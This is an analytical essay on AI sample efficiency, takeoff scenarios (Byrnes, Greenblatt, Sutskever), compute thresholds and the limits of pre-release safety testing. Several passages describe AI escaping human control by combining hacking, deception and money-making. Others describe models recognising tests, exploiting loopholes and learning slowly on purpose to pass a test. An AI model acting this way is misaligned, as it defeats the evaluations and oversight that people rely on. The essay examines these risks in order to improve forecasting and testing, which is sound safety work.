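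This is evidence against a simple link between AI writing code and AI accelerating research. If people still have to direct nearly nine in ten changes, their time can limit the pace of research however fast AI writes code. Because METR examined only Anthropic, the contrast with Anthropic may reflect either a real difference between the companies or a difference in method.

In a *Financial Times* interview published on 29 November, seven weeks after Argon's release, Google DeepMind's leader, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the speed of their release. Faisal (2026) explains in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that the term covers AI helping researchers to design networks, tune settings, generate training data and debug later models. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs without people.

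Both accounts can be true. Google released three more Gemini 4 models by 18 November, so AI may have become more helpful after the October assessment. AI can also be a major factor in a lab's work while overall progress stays on its old trend, if further gains are getting harder to find. The October report deserves more weight on whether progress is accelerating, because it compared progress with an earlier rate and the interview gave no such figure. Neither account measures how efficiently the new models learn.

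## How threat models and safety tests change

Faster AI research doesn't bring every danger closer by the same amount, because AI systems can practise some dangerous tasks millions of times and others only a few times.

### Counting the chances to practise

In an online discussion of EfficientZero, the agent that learned each Atari game from two hours of play, one commenter suggested sorting dangers by listing the tasks that would make AI dangerous, then asking whether anyone could collect 1,000 data points for each task and how many hours each data point would take.

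The figure of 1,000 comes from EfficientZero's two hours of play, which is about 1,000 seven-second clips. The commenter then considered a task where each data point takes 20,000 hours, twice as long as a person ever practises one thing. A thousand data points would take 20 million hours, ten million times EfficientZero's experience. EfficientZero trained for a day on $10,000 worth of hardware. A developer who spent $10 billion in 2030 on chips that were 100 times cheaper, and ran them for 100 days, would have ten billion times as much computation, enough for the extra experience and a network 1,000 times larger.

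If so, a shortage of chips won't stop AI from learning tasks that take years to show a result. But the estimate assumes that AI would learn as efficiently from 20,000-hour clips as from seven-second ones. One reason to doubt this is that EfficientZero's successor never scored in Freeway, where rewards come late.

Another participant objected that records often contain finished work without the thinking behind it. A network trained on an essay with an original idea may simply learn the idea, and be no better at having one. A useful data point therefore has to show what people knew, what they decided and how it turned out. By that standard, the main dangers look roughly like this:

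| Danger | One trial | Time to a result | What probably sets the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking into computer systems | An attack on a practice copy | Seconds to hours | Deployed competence |
| Fraud by conversation | One conversation | Hours to weeks | Deployed competence |
| Guiding a novice through known laboratory work | An answer that an expert can mark | Minutes to days | Deployed competence |
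| Developing something new in a laboratory | A physical experiment | Days to months | Sample efficiency |
| Swinging a national election | A campaign | Months to years | Sample efficiency |
| Escaping human control for good | A real attempt | No safe trials exist | Competence at the component skills, plus learning from surprises |

### Dangers with plentiful practice

In cybersecurity, anyone can copy a program and attack the copy. A failed attempt wastes only computation, and software can check whether a break-in worked. AI models became competent in this field early. AISI found models completing expert-level tasks in 2025. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that one of its models, working with one researcher, had halved the effective key strength of HAWK, a candidate standard for digital signatures. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and state-associated groups already use AI tools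 in real attacks. A forecaster who waited for human-like sample efficiency would have missed both these capabilities and their use in attacks.

Sample efficiency still matters once an intruder is inside an unfamiliar network, because failed attempts can set off alarms. A system that needs 500 tries to learn a company's network layout is much easier to catch than one that needs five. In ARC-AGI-3, models came to need fewer actions than people in games the models had never seen. Those results may be a better guide to this risk than scores on coding tests.

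Fraud also gives quick feedback, since a criminal soon learns whether a victim has paid. A commenter in the EfficientZero discussion worried about criminals who train a model on their own conversations and reward it for the money it brings in. Each success would pay for more training, and nobody outside the group would test the model or know it existed.

### Few, slow or secret trials

One of the two threats in biology is a model that helps a novice carry out work that experts already understand. Much of the relevant knowledge is written down, and experts can grade a model's answers, so ordinary training is enough to make the model a good adviser. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to make biological weapons. Those tests measured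 competence, which was the right thing to measure for this threat.

The other threat is a model that develops something new. Physical experiments take days or weeks no matter how many chips a developer owns, and a secret group can't run many without attracting attention. If a project needed 1,000 experiments and the group could run ten a week, it would take almost two years. A model that needed only 50 experiments would finish in five weeks and place far fewer suspicious orders. Controls on materials and laboratory services therefore delay such a group, but the delay shrinks as sample efficiency improves.

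The division isn't exact. A novice also needs practical skills that nobody has written down, and a model may have to diagnose the novice's mistakes from a few descriptions of failures. A good simulator could replace some experiments, but someone has to build it from real measurements.

Political manipulation shows why counting data points can mislead. If 200 countries each held a national election every four years, there would be 50 a year, or about 4,000 since 1945. That passes the test of 1,000, but the records leave out most of what campaigns privately considered, and no two campaigns faced the same voters. There is far more data on the component skills. An online advertiser can test thousands of messages a day, and Bengio and colleagues cite experiments in which AI-generated content influenced people as effectively as human writing. A model could become a very persuasive writer years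 before it could plan a campaign, and mass-produced persuasive writing may do enough damage on its own to be a concern.

The same is true of a system that tries to escape human control. Nobody can give it 1,000 real attempts to learn from, but it can separately practise the skills an attempt would draw on: hacking, deception and earning money. Counting only complete attempts would therefore make the danger look too distant. How well the system could combine those skills the first time, and recover when something unexpected happened, depends much more on efficient learning.

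### Byrnes's sudden takeoff

These forecasts change if sample efficiency arrives in one jump, as Steven Byrnes expects. He explains why in his 2025 essay *Foom & Doom 1*. "Foom" is slang for a very fast rise to superintelligence.

Byrnes starts from the human cortex, the brain's outer layer, which consists of about 100 million repeating units with broadly the same design. He regards it as a single general learning algorithm that starts almost blank. It has produced farming, science and rockets without any redesign. Byrnes thinks AI researchers will eventually find an algorithm that works this way, and that language models will never become one.

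He also thinks the new algorithm will look useless until shortly before it becomes dangerous. Language models became useful quickly because they imitate human writing, but he thinks imitation can't take them much beyond what people already know. A brain-like learner would have to build its understanding from scratch, as AlphaZero did with board games. Most of the work would go into getting it to do anything language models can't, and the same process would then take it past human level with little extra effort.

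Byrnes guesses that 0 to 30 person-years of research would separate the first impressive result from superintelligence, whereas the *AI 2027* scenario implies millions. In calendar time, that would be two years at most, and possibly no time if one training run passed both points. The jump wouldn't require AI to improve itself. After a day of reading about an unfamiliar subject and trying things out, the resulting system could understand it better than any human expert.

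His most unusual guess is that one consumer gaming card could train a human-level system from scratch, using a thousandth of the computation that language models used in 2022. With some work to spread the job over more chips, training might take a couple of weeks. Tens of thousands of groups could then do it. They wouldn't need revenue to buy chips, and their engineers could make faster progress by improving the algorithm than by preparing early versions for release. They would therefore have little reason to release those versions, and superintelligence would appear in a world much like the present one.

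Byrnes defends the hardware figure elsewhere and is vague about dates ("probably 5–25 years"). In this scenario, a forecaster who tracks the competence of deployed systems gets no warning from the system that matters, because nobody has deployed it.

### Greenblatt's objections

Ryan Greenblatt replied that a bad version of a technology usually comes before a good one. The first brain-like learner might need 1,000 times as much computation as a human lifetime of thought, and reducing that would take a while. People with large clusters would therefore be the first to build one. Greenblatt expects someone to automate large parts of AI research on a big cluster more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card.

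He also doubts that a simple algorithm has to be quick to develop. A 30-page guide could explain most of how language models work, but developing them took many years of research. And developers could combine an early version of the new method with language models or with imitation of human data, which would make its effects visible sooner.

Byrnes answered that imitation would hold such a learner back. A person who hears a sentence they don't understand asks what it means, whereas an imitator learns to repeat it. He compared language models to the Go programs before AlphaGo, which played fairly well but belonged to a different line of development. Greenblatt pointed out that this comparison counts against a sudden takeoff, because it implies that language models would first automate a substantial share of human work, and that the new method would then overtake people over a year or two with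 vast computing resources.

Another commenter argued that evolution can keep a change only if it helps at the time, so if the brain's algorithm has 20 important parts, most of them must have been useful before the rest existed. On this view, AI with only some of the parts should be useful too. The reply was that people copying a finished design can assemble the parts in a different order than evolution did. For example, a modern steam engine copied piece by piece may not run until the last piece is in.

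Greenblatt put the chance of an extreme version at about 3%. In that version, a team with less computing power than 32 Nvidia H100 chips goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any better-resourced group has built powerful AI. This is narrower than Byrnes's scenario, which allows up to two years. Greenblatt gave about 10% to a sudden jump, equal to two years of ordinary progress, that happens before AI can fully automate AI research.

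He treats the huge investment in AI as modest evidence for a gradual takeoff, because that view predicted it and the sudden view made no prediction. He puts the likelihood ratio at about two to one, which would lower someone's confidence in a sudden takeoff from 90% to 82%. The events of 2026 add a little more evidence, because models got better at working out unfamiliar games over eight months, in public, on large clusters, with weak versions first. Byrnes could fairly answer that this shows how language models develop but is only weak evidence about whatever replaces them.

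Byrnes's prediction that language models would remain ordinary research tools looks weaker now that AI has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. He had used the hypothesis as an example of a problem that, like the missing algorithm, might have an elegant answer nobody had found. The proof makes it more likely that AI will find the algorithm too, although Byrnes says he is not sure it matters who finds it, because his main concern is what happens afterwards.

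How sudden the change would be also depends on how much the new method differs from current ones. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an essay by Scott Alexander, traces AI's family tree from the neural networks of the 1950s through modern deep learning around 2010 and the transformer in 2017 to reasoning models in 2024. He expects AGI to use neural networks, and probably deep learning, as today's models do. A method that branched off recently could use existing chips, software and researchers, so it would probably arrive sooner and in more visible steps than one that branched off decades ago.

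### Sutskever's fast learner

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI), described a different route in a November 2025 interview with Patel. He imagines releasing something like a "superintelligent 15-year-old", an eager student that doesn't know much. Developers would send it out to become a programmer or a doctor, and it would learn on the job by trial and error. Sutskever thinks the term AGI has misled people, because humans also lack most of the skills used in the economy and have to learn them.

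In this picture, an AI system becomes sample-efficient before it becomes competent. A test at release would show modest skills, and the system's later abilities would depend on where people put it to work. Patel added that copies could learn different jobs and pool what they learned. The result would amount to a superintelligence even if no AI ever improved its own software.

Sutskever expects release to be gradual, and he had come to put more weight on that over the previous year. He said developers have to show people powerful AI because it is hard to imagine. He predicted that once AI felt powerful, companies would become far more cautious about safety, and governments and the public would want to act. He also expects several powerful AI systems to appear at about the same time.

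Sutskever said his company, SSI, didn't need the largest possible cluster to prove that its ideas work. But he thinks a system running on a continent-sized cluster would be extremely powerful, and that capping the power of such systems would help, though he didn't know how to do it. SSI has since sought more hardware. In July, SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reported the deal, and in August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) put the company's total funding at $7 billion.

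| | Byrnes | Greenblatt | Sutskever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning before superintelligence | Zero to two years, mostly unnoticed | Six months to a few years, possibly a decade | Gradual release while the system learns |
| Who could build it | Tens of thousands of groups | At first, only groups with very large clusters | Several developers at about the same time |
| What limits on computing power would do | Very little | Help at first, then less each year | Restrict how powerful released systems become |

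Sutskever's route gives more public warning than Byrnes's, but the warning period could still be short. If copies of the AI pool their experience, how quickly they go from apprentice to expert depends on how many are working. And a company might release a fast learner gradually only if it believed no competitor was about to release one all at once.

### Whether limits on chips would still work

Byrnes concludes that laws aimed at giant data centres would help only slightly. A common reply is that efficient learning needs more computation, so the best learners will still need the most chips. The June 2026 essay that tries to explain away the efficiency gap argues this, and both the ensembles trained on a fixed text and EfficientZero V2's imagined practice support it.

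But a learner can use more computation per example and still use less in total. At Erdil's figure of 10¹⁵ operations a second, a brain performs about 6 × 10²³ operations in 20 years. A person encounters about 200 million words in that time, which works out to about 3 × 10¹⁵ operations per word. A language model with 5 trillion parameters uses about 4 × 10¹³ operations per word in training, some 80 times fewer. Yet if the model trains on 40 trillion tokens, it uses 1.2 × 10²⁷ operations in total, about 1,900 times more than the brain. These ratios are only rough, because the brain also uses much of its computation for sight and movement, and estimates of its speed vary by orders of magnitude.

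The next table compares that estimate with Byrnes's. Google's PaLM, one of the largest language models of 2022, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so a thousandth of that is 2.5 × 10²¹. The last column assumes gaming cards that each perform 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

| Learner | Training computation | Gaming cards needed to finish in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's guess | 2.5 × 10²¹ | 3 |
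| As compute-efficient as a brain | 6 × 10²³ | about 700 |
| Language model with 5 trillion parameters | 1.2 × 10²⁷ | about 1.4 million |

Existing laws set much higher compute thresholds. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB-53, from 2025, applies to models above 10²⁶. These thresholds determine which developers have extra safety duties, but don't limit how much computation developers can use. A learner as compute-efficient as the brain would fall below both thresholds. About 700 cards at $2,000 each would cost roughly $1.4 million.

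If Greenblatt is right that the first fast learner will need a lot of compute, the thresholds would cover it for a while. Suppose it takes 10²⁷ operations and that requirement halves every eight months, a popular estimate of how quickly compute efficiency improves. The requirement would fall below California's threshold after 2.2 years, below the EU's after 4.4 years and to Byrnes's level after about 12 years. If automated research cut the requirement tenfold each year, those periods would shrink to one year, two years and 5.6 years.

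Limits on chips could still restrict how many copies of a fast learner run at once, which matters if its power comes from pooling the experience of many copies. Byrnes doubts that such limits would be enough, because he thinks the world may already have enough chips to run hundreds of millions of human-level systems. He thinks a deliberate slowdown is possible only if one group is far ahead and keeps its algorithm secret, and he expects even that to gain only months. His pessimism depends almost entirely on the gaming-card estimate. At the brain-like figure in the table, thousands of companies and universities could build such a system, but most individuals could not.

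### Thresholds for capability and for pace

Company safety policies mostly track competence. A developer names a dangerous capability, tests for it, and promises stronger safeguards if a model has it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, explains how this worked in the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy set required protections for each capability level, and Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put them in place before reaching the next level. Such policies have since influenced SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated one in 2025.

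Anthropic substantially rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. The current version (Anthropic, 2026) took effect in July. It gives risk reports a large role and includes rules for external review.

Capability thresholds work well for dangerous skills that models can practice extensively, because a test can show that a model is close to the threshold, and the next model will probably be closer. They are poorly suited to a model that learns quickly, because the same model may score low on the day of the test and high a month later.

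Anthropic also has a threshold for the pace of research, which applies when AI could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers noticed that this could mean doubling either the rate at which overall capabilities improve or researchers' productivity, so Anthropic added a clearer definition in version 3.1. Cotra estimates that doubling overall progress takes around ten times the labour, so the difference between the two readings is large.

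In November 2026, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met this threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, and said current models had not yet shown such a speed-up.

A pace threshold can give earlier warning than a capability threshold, because it concerns what a developer may be able to build next. But it doesn't measure sample efficiency either. Anthropic could cross it with better data and faster engineering, without making its models more sample-efficient. A small group that discovered Byrnes's algorithm could stay far below the threshold, because the discovery might take only a few people and no AI assistance.

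### What a test before release misses

In the notation used earlier, a test before release measures P(n₀, π), the model's performance after the n₀ samples it has seen. If the model keeps learning, its performance after m more samples is P(n₀ + m, π), and the test does not measure the difference. *Foom & Doom 1* makes the same point about AI that learns continuously, which might fail to understand something during a test and work it out later.

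How long a test result stays valid depends on how fast relevant experience accumulates. Suppose a model needs m* more samples to reach a dangerous level, k copies are working, and each copy meets r relevant situations a day. If the copies share everything they learn, the time until they reach that level is

t = m* / (k·r) days.

Suppose 1,000 copies of a model each encounter one relevant situation a day and pool their experience. A slow learner that needs 300,000 samples takes 300 days, while a fast one that needs 300 takes about seven hours. If the copies can't pool their experience, the fast learner takes 300 days and the slow one more than 800 years. So a rule against pooling could keep a test result valid for far longer, though it would also remove much of the commercial value.

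Today's commercial agents are easier to test because they keep what they have learned in notes and saved skills, which a tester can read and load. But a test of a fresh agent still misses whatever is in a customer's files. An agent with six months of notes about one organisation's systems may be able to do things there that the same model couldn't do in a laboratory.

Learning could also undo a model's safeguards if catastrophic forgetting weakens its training to refuse dangerous requests. A developer would then have to test for lost safeguards as well as new abilities.

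Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. Safety tests could therefore miss dangerous abilities even in a model that learns nothing after release.

Fine-tuning a model before testing it addresses part of this problem. Testers train a copy of the model on examples of the worrying task, remove its habit of refusing, and measure what it can do. Before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss models in 2025, OpenAI trained one of them to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, because anyone who downloaded the weights could try the same.

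When a safety test involves training the model, the result depends on how much training the testers do. If 500 examples barely change the score, then 500 aren't enough for that model, but 50,000 might be, and 500 might be enough for the next model.

### Measuring how fast a model learns

Testers could learn more from the same work by recording a model's score at several points, such as after 0, 10, 100 and 1,000 training examples. Suppose two models both score 20% on a dangerous task without training, and the threshold is 50%. After 100 examples, one scores 25% and the other 60%. An ordinary test, run without training, would treat them alike, but anyone with 100 examples could train the second model past the threshold.

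If forecasts tracked sample efficiency, safety tests would need separate learning curves for examples in the input, notes kept between sessions, and weight updates, because a model can learn quickly from one and slowly from another. Testers should also report how much computation the model used for each curve. Otherwise, a gain from thinking longer about each example could look like a better learning algorithm.

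Some of the methods already exist. Continual Learning Bench compares agents with a fresh one, and testers could do the same for an agent that had worked in a realistic company network for a month. They could also have ten copies of an agent learn different parts of a job, then give the pooled lessons to an eleventh copy and test it. After release, they could repeat the safety tests with the agent's accumulated notes loaded, at intervals based on how fast the model learned before release.

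The best way to compare models over time would be to test them on material that none has been trained on, such as an invented programming language or a made-up set of laboratory procedures. Testers would count how many examples each new model needs to reach a fixed score. A drop from 1,000 examples to 500 in a year would be slow progress, but a drop to ten would be a warning that the scarcity of records about a dangerous skill might no longer prevent models from learning it. Developers could publish the number of examples needed without revealing how they trained the model.

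Such a series would also be the most direct check on Byrnes's scenario, but it would cover only the developers who took part. A small group working in private wouldn't report its results, and early versions of its system might perform too badly to attract attention.

The tests also have weaknesses. Developers can train models on similar tasks, as they may have done with ARC-AGI-3, which would reduce the number of examples a model needs to learn an invented language without making it learn anything else faster. A model that recognised the test could also learn slowly on purpose. In biology, nobody should collect the most informative examples in one place, so testers would have to use harmless substitutes and assume that a model that learns an invented chemistry quickly would learn real chemistry at a similar rate.
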